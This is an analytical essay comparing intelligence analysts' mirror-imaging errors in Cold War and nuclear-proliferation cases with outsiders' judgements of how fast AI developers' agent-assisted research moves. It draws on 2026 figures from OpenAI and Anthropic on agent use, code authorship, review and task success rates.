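# Do outsiders misjudge how fast AI developers' automated research moves?

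## What does it mean to mirror-image an AI developer's research?

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now use those systems in their own research to write code, run experiments and go through the results. The speed of that research affects how soon more capable systems arrive and how long governments and others have to prepare. Outsiders can observe very little of it, so they fill the gaps with assumptions. The easiest assumption is that the work goes on much as it would if they were doing it themselves. Intelligence analysts call this mirror imaging.

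Heuer (1999) defines mirror imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. The definition comes from *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which collects articles Heuer first wrote for colleagues at the CIA. An analyst who starts a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror imaging. Heuer's examples concern what other governments want and fear, such as the mistaken belief that the threat of American sanctions would keep India from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into the other side's thinking may have to rely on mirror imaging, but says the resulting judgement deserves little confidence.

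Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, traced the error to a drive for coherence. In an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), he describes well-informed analysts who read a leader's speeches and biographies and question people who have met the leader. Their knowledge is usually good enough, but where it runs out, they unknowingly fill the gaps with whatever would make sense to them as "American-trained rationalists". Davis, too, was writing mainly about intentions and the weighing of risks.

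Mirror-imaging can affect judgments about methods as well as motives, so an analyst who knows exactly what the other side wants can still be wrong about how it pursues that goal. Clark, in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, mentions American missile experts who read American design practice into a Soviet rocket, and War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* applies the term to a 1940s forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb that relied on the experience of American industry. AI developers' motives are fairly plain, since they say openly that they want better models. Outsiders are most likely to make wrong assumptions about how long each step takes, who has to check it before the next one starts, and what the company publishes. An academic, for example, may expect a good result to appear as a paper within months, because academic careers depend on papers, but a company can use the result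 without publishing it.

There is also some psychological evidence that people misjudge pace in this way. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, explains that people estimating how long a task will take tend to consult their own experience or run through the task in their heads. In one experiment described in the chapter, people who had to solve an anagram unaided were good at judging how hard others would find it. People who had earlier seen the answer in a list of words solved it faster and judged badly, because they relied on their own speed. So experience is a decent guide to somebody else's pace as long as both work under the same conditions. This point carries over to AI, though Spellman was not writing about it. A researcher who has trained models by hand can judge a team that does the same, but that experience becomes a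 worse guide once the team changes its tools, even though it feels just as reliable to the researcher.

### The research loop

An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing, running and correcting code. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems, including agents, to do part or all of the research and engineering that improves AI systems.

Tracking that automation requires a list of the tasks involved in the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, provides one in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories and is modelled on a US database that breaks about a thousand occupations down into tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, then adopted the six categories as the phases of the company's own work: decide, design, build,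 run, analyse and communicate.

For example, suppose a researcher suspects that a language model could process long documents with less computation if it compared each word with only some of the earlier words instead of all of them. Researchers call this sparse attention, and there are many ways to choose which words to compare.

Someone first has to *decide* that the idea is worth trying. The researcher writes half a page, and a team lead weighs it against other proposals. They all compete for experiment compute, the computing power a developer uses for research trials rather than for final training runs or serving customers. At this stage, a human team waits for a meeting and for the people with authority to decide.

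To *design* the experiment, the researcher decides which selection rule to test, how small a model to test it on, what to compare it against, and what result would count as success. This is fairly quick. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning take little time compared with carrying out the plans. If the researcher has to wait for anything, it is a colleague's comments.

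Then someone has to *build* the code and the datasets, which took most of the time in 2024. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. The researcher in the example writes code that fails, then looks for the bug, and has to wait until after lunch for the infrastructure team to answer a question. Once the code works, the researcher waits again for another engineer to review it. Agents can make this phase much shorter, because several can write different variants at once and an agent can look into an obscure error message straight away.

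The next phase is to run the experiment. The job queues for chips and then trains for some days. If it crashes at two in the morning, a human team finds out at nine, but an agent monitoring the run can restart it right away. The agent cannot make the chips calculate faster, although it may find a way to make the code use them more efficiently.

Next the team has to *analyse* the results, which is harder to delegate to an agent than it sounds. Suppose the sparse version does worse than the ordinary one. Either the idea is bad or the code is wrong. One of Owen's interviewees asked whether a researcher should give up on a method when an agent reports that it failed, or suspect the agent. A good result on a small model may not hold on a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which agents far outdid two human researchers on a problem in AI safety, yet the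 result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So a promising idea goes back into the queue for a bigger test, which needs more chips and takes longer.

Last, the researcher has to *communicate* the findings, answer objections and ask for a place in the next core training run, the large and expensive run that produces a new model. The loop therefore ends as it began, with a decision. If a core run started last week, the idea has to wait for the next one, however quickly it got this far. OpenAI says more generally that a failure in any part of the process can hold up the entire loop.

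The six phases describe how people do research, which limits their use here. Epoch AI concedes in a footnote that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human R&D at all. A list based on human workflows would then miss that progress. As a small example, researchers have to write a memo summarising an experiment's main lessons, but agents may have other ways of passing findings to one another. An outsider who looks only for faster versions of these phases can therefore mirror-image a developer even when trying to avoid it.

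### The two errors and the picture between them

The human-pace assumption is that a developer's research still moves at the speed of a human team, with that team's delays and habits. The frictionless-automation assumption is that once AI does most of the tasks, research speeds up in full proportion, with nothing else holding it back. Between them lies partial acceleration, in which some steps are many times faster and the others limit the overall speed.

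Some made-up durations for the sparse-attention idea show how far apart these can be.

| Phase | Human team (working days) | Team with agents (working days) | What takes up the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 4 | 4 | People weighing rival proposals |
| Design | 2 | 1 | A colleague's comments |
| Build | 20 | 1 | Review of the finished code |
| Run | 8 | 7 | The chips |
| Analyse | 4 | 2 | Working out whether to trust the result |
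| Communicate | 2 | 2 | Persuading those in charge of the core run |
| Total | 40 | 17 | |

An outsider who holds the human-pace assumption expects a verdict on the idea after 40 days. Another hears that building has become twenty times faster, applies that figure to the whole process, and expects a verdict after two days. The verdict actually takes 17 days, so the whole process is about 2.4 times as fast as before.

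Partial acceleration can still be large. If building had taken 35 of the original 40 days and the other five had stayed the same, the same twentyfold gain would have cut the total to under seven days. Another measure of speed is how much a team learns in a given time. Agents might build ten variants in the time they need for one, and the team would then learn far more in the same 17 days, if it had enough compute to run all ten experiments side by side. Anthropic says that doing the work now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. The company also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

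Mirror imaging may seem the wrong name for this mistake, because Heuer's warning assumes that people in other cultures think differently, whereas many of the people who study AI developers share a language and training with the staff, and some used to work there. That shared background does make them better judges of what the staff want, but it may make them worse judges of pace. Davis described a "paradox of expertise": specialists have the most to unlearn before they can accept that a familiar pattern has broken. Someone who left a developer in 2024 correctly remembers that coding and debugging took up much of the time, but the way of working has since changed.

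The frictionless-automation assumption has a different appeal, because a forecast of more labour is easy to read as a forecast of proportionally more research. Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), expects the effective workforce of each leading American developer to grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems that neither sleep nor eat. A reader who concludes that a hundred times the workers will produce a hundred times the results is assuming that the loop in which models improve models keeps running without any loss of efficiency. Nathan Lambert identifies this premise in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) and rejects it, because more agents and more compute on one problem bring more repetition and waste. Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.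 That is also a forecast, but anyone who expects research to grow in proportion to the workforce still needs to argue that efficiency will hold.

This second error is also mirror imaging, even though the observer doesn't picture the laboratory as a human team, because the observer still fills a gap in their knowledge with something familiar. It may be a computer program, which finishes sooner, roughly in proportion, on a faster processor. Or it may be the observer's own afternoon with a coding agent that did a week's work by dinner. An observer who treats a laboratory as one fast program is projecting their own working conditions onto it. The afternoon involved one user and one small project, whereas a laboratory has a queue for chips, a shared codebase that can break, and people whose approval is needed. A laboratory also sometimes stops on purpose, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer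 of 2026 when it paused part of its training to tighten security.

The projection could become less wrong over time. In *Four views of AI automation*, Daniel Paleka expects the concepts of "AI lab" and "model" to converge as models make more of the company's decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI still seemed some way from that point. By the company's account, people set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

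### What an outsider sees

Either error would be easy to correct if outsiders could watch the research directly. Instead, they see papers, new models, the prices that developers charge for using them, and whatever the companies and their staff choose to say. They do not see most of the experiments, and they see hardly any of the failures. Knowing how many ideas a team tried and dropped in a month would help a good deal in judging its speed. A July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that outside knowledge of AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

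Outsiders also do not see the models that a developer has built but not released. The same workshop found that companies often use new models in their own research before the public gets them. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. A model's launch date is therefore a poor guide to when it began to speed up research, and an outsider who judges a laboratory's tools by its products on sale may be a generation behind.

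Outsiders sometimes get a glimpse of a developer's internal research. OpenAI's account of its research included a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents, which rose steeply in late July 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) guessed that this was when staff gained access to the model that the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is sensible, but a larger budget or a better tool for running many agents at once could have caused the same rise, and the chart alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

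## Has assuming familiar working methods misled analysts of secret programs before?

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge secret work from partial evidence like that chart, and they have sometimes filled the gaps by assuming that other countries work the way their own does. American analysts misjudged a Soviet submarine, Iraq's uranium enrichment and India's nuclear tests at least partly for this reason. In 1976, a panel of outside experts called Team B tried to rid American estimates of this assumption, known as mirror imaging, but made different mistakes.

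### The titanium submarine

In 1969, people walking beside the Neva in Leningrad saw a small, modern-looking submarine at a shipyard that had previously built diesel boats. American naval analysts classified it as another diesel because of the yard's history, but Herb Lord, a senior submarine analyst, soon decided that it was nuclear-powered. Lord also noticed unusually shiny pieces of hull near the assembly area and spent about eight years collecting reports of similar pieces. The reports suggested that the submarines were made of titanium, which is stronger than steel, weighs a third less and is essentially non-magnetic. NATO named the class Alfa.

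*Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 2007) recounts the argument that followed. Thamm took over the case in 1978 and agreed with Lord, so this is the winning side's account, but it presents the doubters' view as reasonable. Welders must shield titanium from air with a gas such as argon. Western experts accepted that Soviet workers could do this with small aircraft parts in sealed chambers, but thought it impractical or impossible with huge hull sections in a dirty shipyard.

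The CIA brought analysts, metallurgists and submarine designers together in 1978 to settle the matter. Most agreed that the shiny pieces were submarine parts, and most were certain the material was not ordinary submarine steel. Many leading metallurgists still believed the Soviets probably could not bend and weld thick titanium plate in a shipyard. One expert presented several dozen formulae from published literature as proof that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water. A few people suggested that the pieces were just covered in aluminium paint.

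Yet the CIA had argued in a 1971 paper that the Soviets had learned, after years of work, to shape and weld heavy titanium plates. Informants also reported small crews, of 15 in some cases and 18 to 45 in others. The team around Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, thought that nobody could operate a nuclear submarine with so few people and that automating its vital controls would be irresponsible. Analysts therefore put the reports aside for a while, although some Western navies had already automated their submarines with considerable success.

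In March 1979, American sensors detected the second Alfa submarine on trials in the Barents Sea, moving at more than 40 knots under water. It had a titanium hull, a reactor cooled by liquid metal, and enough automation to operate with a small crew. The sceptics had judged what was possible by what American shipyards and the American navy would do.

Analysts also assumed that Soviet designers avoided risk because Soviet society punished failure, and that they improved old designs step by step. This assumption came from decades of watching the Soviet navy, not from mirror imaging, and it had been right about earlier submarines. So an analyst who never thought about American practice could still have misjudged the Alfa by expecting the Soviets to continue as before.

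The sceptics were right that the work was difficult, though. Almost all the reports mentioned trouble welding the titanium, and the first boat took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two. Its liquid-metal coolant then spilled during sea trials. An analyst in 1969 who correctly believed the hull was titanium, but assumed it took no longer to build than a steel one, would have expected a fleet of Alfas by the early 1970s. The class only became operational in 1978.

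### Calutrons in Iraq

Natural uranium contains very little of the lighter isotope that bombs need, so a weapons program has to separate it from the rest. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas very fast. Calutrons send electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. Calutrons are large and use a lot of electricity. The United States built them for the Hiroshima bomb and stopped using them soon after the war.

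UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that Iraq had adopted the method on an industrial scale. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimated that the whole nuclear program cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Few people had been looking for calutrons. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither Russia nor America believed any country would use such obsolete technology, and intelligence agencies assumed they would spot such a large, power-hungry plant early. *Lessons from Iraq*, from the American energy research organisation RMI, blames government experts for thinking more about how they would make a bomb than about how Iraq could. The old method had clear advantages for Iraq. The Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that the scientific literature described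 it more completely than any other, and that it spared Iraq the difficulty of getting round export controls on more advanced equipment. The United States had declassified the details decades earlier.

This case is weaker evidence than the Alfa. The experts had expected centrifuges, and the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that Iraq was working on those too, so their mistake was to consider only that route. Some people also dispute that the calutrons surprised everybody. The physicist André Gsponer claims in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he worked out in 1979 that Iraq meant to build them, but he did not write a report on this until 1995. The accounts of what governments had assumed come from outside commentators writing after the discovery, when the error was easy to see.

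The discovery also led some observers to overestimate Iraq's progress. In July 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported that knowledgeable people now believed Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year without the war. A year later, Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from just having enough material for one. Even counting from the end of the war in February 1991, Iraq would have had that material in August 1992 at the earliest.

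Outsiders could make a similar mistake about AI. An outsider who expects automated research to depend on an elegant new system might overlook a developer that gets its results by having ordinary agents try thousands of variations. This could be a sensible choice for a company with plenty of chips and few experienced researchers, though the outsider may consider it wasteful. After learning of it, the outsider might then overestimate how much the company had achieved.

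### India's nuclear tests

On 11 May 1998, India began a series of nuclear tests that American intelligence had failed to predict. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the director of the CIA and presented his findings at a CIA news conference (1998). His "bottom line" was that intelligence officials and policymakers had expected India's new governing party, the BJP, to "behave as we behave".

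The BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". American officials treated this like a Western party's campaign promise, made to win votes and dropped once the party saw how hard governing was. They also counted on the threat of sanctions to deter it, as in Heuer's example. But the BJP meant what it had written, and Jeremiah thought it was keen to act quickly because its previous government had lasted 13 days.

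Jeremiah described a second error, which concerned methods. The agencies were watching India's nuclear activity, but they looked for what their own systems led them to expect, "not necessarily the way [the Indians] went about doing it". India had developed its program itself, without copying the American, Russian, Chinese or French programs, and some of its features were hard to observe.

India was also hiding the work. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) explains that American agencies had spotted test preparations at the Pokharan site in late 1995, and diplomats had protested. Many observers credit the protest with stopping that test, but it may also have shown the Indians what American satellites could see. In 1998 they avoided preparations that satellites would easily detect and kept the plan within a small circle of officials and ministers. Meanwhile, Indian leaders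 told the Americans that they were reviewing their security policy and would do nothing hasty.

Mirror imaging only partly explains the failure. When a reporter asked how much of it was an intelligence failure and how much was India's success at keeping a secret, Jeremiah answered, "About equal." The agencies were also short of people. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task before the tests. Afterward, ten analysts reviewed the material for five days and could piece together signs that something might have been going on. They also knew what to look for, which helped because there had been activity at the site for years.

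Of all the evidence in these cases, the BJP's manifesto is the closest to a developer's announcement that it intends to automate its research. It is risky to discount such an announcement because technology companies often promise more than they deliver, but it is equally risky to take everything a secretive organisation says at face value. The Indian government's reassurances in April 1998 were also public statements of policy, and they misled the people who believed them.

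### Team B

National Intelligence Estimates are the American intelligence agencies' joint judgements for the president and other senior officials. In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the president thought the estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. The board persuaded George Bush, then the director of the CIA, to let three panels of outsiders examine the same data. Two panels studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to Pipes's panel.

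In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Pipes and colleagues called mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of past misunderstandings. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so intelligence analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. The panel argued that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's complaint about the earlier estimates had some basis. In 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, and Senator Malcolm Wallop added a separate defence of Team B. He recalled that the estimators had first judged that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When the Soviets came close to the American number, the estimators thought they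 were unlikely to exceed it by much, but the Soviets then did. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) also credits Team B with exposing habits that continue to distort American assessments.

Team B's replacement for the projection it had rejected was flawed. One chapter of its report deals with Soviet attempts to find American missile submarines. Navies usually listen for submarines, but the Soviets had put a lot of money into other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or the magnetic disturbance it causes. The official estimators thought the Soviets had little chance of success within ten years. Team B pointed to the size of the research effort, found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems.

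An ordinary explanation was that the research had not worked. The panel did hedge, writing that the implication "could be" a hidden deployment and admitting that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance. Still, it treated a lack of evidence for a weapon as a hint that the weapon existed. People who reason this way will struggle to discover that they are wrong, because a search that finds nothing only makes the system seem better hidden. The panel also reasoned that the Soviets ought to have had something to show for a decade of heavy spending. Observers who assume frictionless automation make the same inference when they count a developer's agents and expect results to match.

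Rejecting mirror imaging made this easier, because once the panel had decided that the estimators' caution came from American habits of thought, it could dismiss a cautious judgement without answering the evidence behind it. It had no similar suspicion of alarming judgements, and even relied on American practice when it pointed to a bigger threat. One example was the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that might or might not have been meant for attacks on the United States. The panel acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers, had rarely practised refuelling and flew the bomber on fairly short missions, all of which suggested targets closer to home. It replied that the US Air Force planned to refuel its FB-111, which had a shorter range, several times on the way to Soviet targets. This showed that the Backfire could reach America, but it was weak evidence that the Soviets intended to use it that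 way.

The exercise also covered the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, later compared the American estimates with Soviet documents. In 1974, American agencies estimated the accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads at about 470 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. After outsiders challenged this figure in 1976, the estimators generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet documents give 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate had overstated the missiles' accuracy and the revision increased the error.

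Podvig regards that revision as minor in itself, but it mattered more in combination with a later mistake. The Soviets began testing improved missiles in 1977, and the agencies mistook them for a generation they had expected in the 1980s. They estimated the missiles' accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, when it was actually around 350 to 430. By 1981, official estimates were that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's land-based missile silos in a well-executed strike. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991, about ten years later than estimated. Estimators had previously made the opposite error and been too slow to expect a Soviet build-up.

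The Senate committee accepted that outsiders should review the estimates, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. The panel wrote that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought this sensible, because the point was to find out why the official estimates had been misleading, and people who already agreed with them would have been little help. This is a fair defence of the panel as a critic but a poor reason to adopt its own estimates, since the organisers had chosen nobody to look for overestimates of the threat.

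### How far the comparison carries

People investigate failures much more often than routine successes, so cases like these cannot show how often a familiar working method is a good guide. It may be a good guide most of the time. In the essay that Bruce introduced, Davis says an expert's mental model regularly produces satisfactory judgements, because events usually continue in the direction they were already going. Davis also repeats a remark that an open mind is "as dysfunctional as an empty mind". Nobody has properly counted the successes and failures. In a foreword to Cooper (2005), *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote that there was no adequate set of case studies covering both.

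AI developers are also much easier to study than weapons programs. Their researchers leave to join other companies or start new ones, and take their knowledge of the work with them. An Iraqi calutron engineer could not resign and join a competitor. Customers can buy access to released models and try them on research tasks, whereas nobody outside the Soviet navy could test an Alfa submarine. The companies also publish some accounts of how they work. Outsiders are therefore less likely to make wild guesses about methods, although testing a finished model tells them little about how long the research behind it took.

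Voluntary disclosures can also mislead, in either direction. Most weapons programs try to look smaller than they are, but on Davis's account, Iraq stayed deliberately vague in 2002 about whether it had weapons of mass destruction because Saddam Hussein did not want Iran to know that it had none. A company that wants investors and recruits may gain from looking faster than it is, while one that fears regulation or competitors may prefer to look slower. An outsider therefore cannot correct a company's account simply by assuming that its research is always moving faster than it admits.

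The weapons cases also concerned questions that eventually had a plain answer, such as whether the submarine had a titanium hull or whether India tested a bomb. Research speed is a matter of degree, and it can change while somebody is still measuring it. Lord had about eight years to collect reports on the Alfa, and they stayed relevant because the Soviets were still building the same class of submarine at the end of that period. AI developers can change their research methods within months, so if an outsider took even a year to assemble a careful account of a developer's methods, it might be out of date by the time it was finished.

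## How do researchers at the leading developers work with AI in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their own staff use agents, and some of those figures went out of date within months. OpenAI released its main set in September 2026, and by October the typical researcher there was using agents about four times as heavily as in mid-August. Anthropic published its fullest account in June and has added to it since. Both companies describe in some detail what people and agents do, but they are much vaguer about how long a piece of research takes. Readers can therefore use the figures to disprove some beliefs about how the work is done, but not to work out how fast the research moves.

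OpenAI's figures count everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI ranked them by how much they used agents. In mid-August, the median person in that ranking used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. These amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different.

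Coding-agent use at OpenAI has grown very fast. OpenAI's chart shows the median rising from about $50 a day in April to about $150 in June. Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that use had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The latest figure, an October median of $2,400 a day, fits that pace. It comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises an update OpenAI published in November.

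Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes, in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, presumably without doing 13 times as much legal work. Long answers, failed attempts and unused drafts all add to the count, so it is a good measure of how much people rely on agents but a poor measure of what they achieve.

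### Working hours

People work about eight hours a day, which limits what a human team can do. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts this at 24.8 hours of agent runtime per human workday. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

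So outsiders can no longer work out how many hours of work go into OpenAI's research from its headcount. It is less clear whether the research continues all night, because OpenAI's total does not separate day from night. About 24 hours of runtime could come from one agent running round the clock or from three agents running only while the researcher is at a desk. Some overnight work is likely, because researchers increasingly have agents monitor training runs, which continue through the night.

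The 3.1 figure also doesn't mean OpenAI has gained three extra employees for each one it had. An agent can write in ten minutes what takes a person a day, but it can spend eight hours on an approach a person would have dropped after one. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses roughly twelve times as much AI as the median researcher, so a minority of heavy users may account for much of the total. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

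Anthropic's ratio looks higher than OpenAI's, but the two ratios don't show which company's researchers rely more on agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. That ratio counts only interactive agents and covers the whole company, including sales staff, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation.

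### One task at a time

OpenAI's researchers plainly start new tasks before earlier ones finish. At eight hours each, 5.7 agent-workdays come to more than 45 hours, more than one agent could run in a day. The Rundown AI also reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A peak may last only a few minutes, though. OpenAI also counted subagents as running agents in its September figures, so a researcher with four agents may have given a single instruction.

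Researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company started tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, rose too, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over the same period. More computing power could let researchers run more experiments even without agents. A ten-minute test also counts the same as a week of training, so a team could double its experiments and learn little more.

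### Asking colleagues

Researchers on human teams lose time waiting for answers, but this seems to have become less common at OpenAI. Researchers there now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support. Attendance also fell during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for people whose experiments had gone wrong. One team has stopped holding its sessions and spends the time improving its systems. OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where researchers are asking these questions instead.

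The most likely reason for the drop in questions is that researchers now ask agents instead. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, gives some of the numbers behind OpenAI's charts. Between January and August, agents' daily output per researcher grew by about 198,000 tokens for research and infrastructure code, 159,000 for technical help and review, and 133,000 for starting, monitoring and debugging runs. Output for technical help and review thus grew about 80% as much as output for code. Researchers may also have fewer questions because systems have become more reliable, particularly if other teams have been fixing their systems too.

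One employee whom Anthropic quotes describes the same change with some regret. In the employee's account, colleagues used to rely on one another for small favours, such as help getting a script running, and each favour left them a little more aware of one another. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything in return, but colleagues have lost the contact that came with those favours. Anthropic's staff had raised this concern before the agents of 2026 existed. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes a 2025 study in which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, interviewed 53, and found concern about reduced collaboration.

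All of this is about technical questions. Researchers also talk to colleagues to get criticism of a design, or to persuade a team lead that an idea deserves computing chips, and a quiet support channel doesn't show that those conversations have become shorter or rarer. As far as outsiders can tell, the assumption that people wait for one another still holds for those conversations.

### Writing code

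In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining code includes some that other software generated. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

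Researchers at Anthropic no longer type most of their own code. How much more they accomplish as a result is harder to say. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic's introduction instead compares the eightfold figure with 2021–2025, though output had already begun to climb in 2025.) The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Coding is also only one phase of research.

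Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of anyone's time. They made the system more reliable, which is a real benefit and may help research, but it is different from finishing planned work sooner.

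The most recent figure shows the problem with counting lines even more clearly. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese financial site, reports that, according to Anthropic's amended share prospectus, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the item is accurate and the company counted the same way as before, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Agents were probably writing longer code, or more code of the kind that nobody had bothered to write before, since it is hard to believe that the engineers got five times as much done.

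### Reviewing code

On a human team, a colleague reads each change before it goes into the shared codebase. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change first, looking for bugs, security flaws and other defects. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where customers use Claude. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time.

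Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review Claude's code, and it calls human review a new bottleneck. Outsiders are therefore still right to assume that work sometimes waits for a person to check it, though wrong if they assume that only people check code. Anthropic's account doesn't say how long the work waits or how many changes go through without a person reading them closely.

Outside research suggests that the wait can get longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The average firm in the sample probably has less practice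 with agents than Anthropic and may have no automated reviewer, so the effect inside an AI developer could be smaller. It could also be larger, since agents there produce much more code per person.

People have to read more than code. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They describe how staff respond with "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents and building tools to see what they are doing, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

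Sometimes a person only has to answer one question. In one of Anthropic's examples, which The Rundown AI retells, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. An outsider who imagined an engineer spending a day on the fault would greatly overestimate how long it took. But if the engineer is asleep, a repair that took minutes won't be deployed until morning.

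### Finishing a task without help

OpenAI's researchers use agents for more kinds of work than they did at the start of the year. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, though it is weak evidence by itself. Advice to abandon a project may take fifty tokens, while a program takes thousands, so agents could influence many decisions while producing few planning tokens. In the November update, staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

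The companies also measure how often agents succeed, and each measure has its own definition of success.

| Measure | What counts | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most open-ended tasks | A Claude model judges that the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| OpenAI, tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | The agent finishes without anyone stepping in | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
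| OpenAI, tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | The agent finishes without anyone stepping in | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |
| Anthropic, share of all AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

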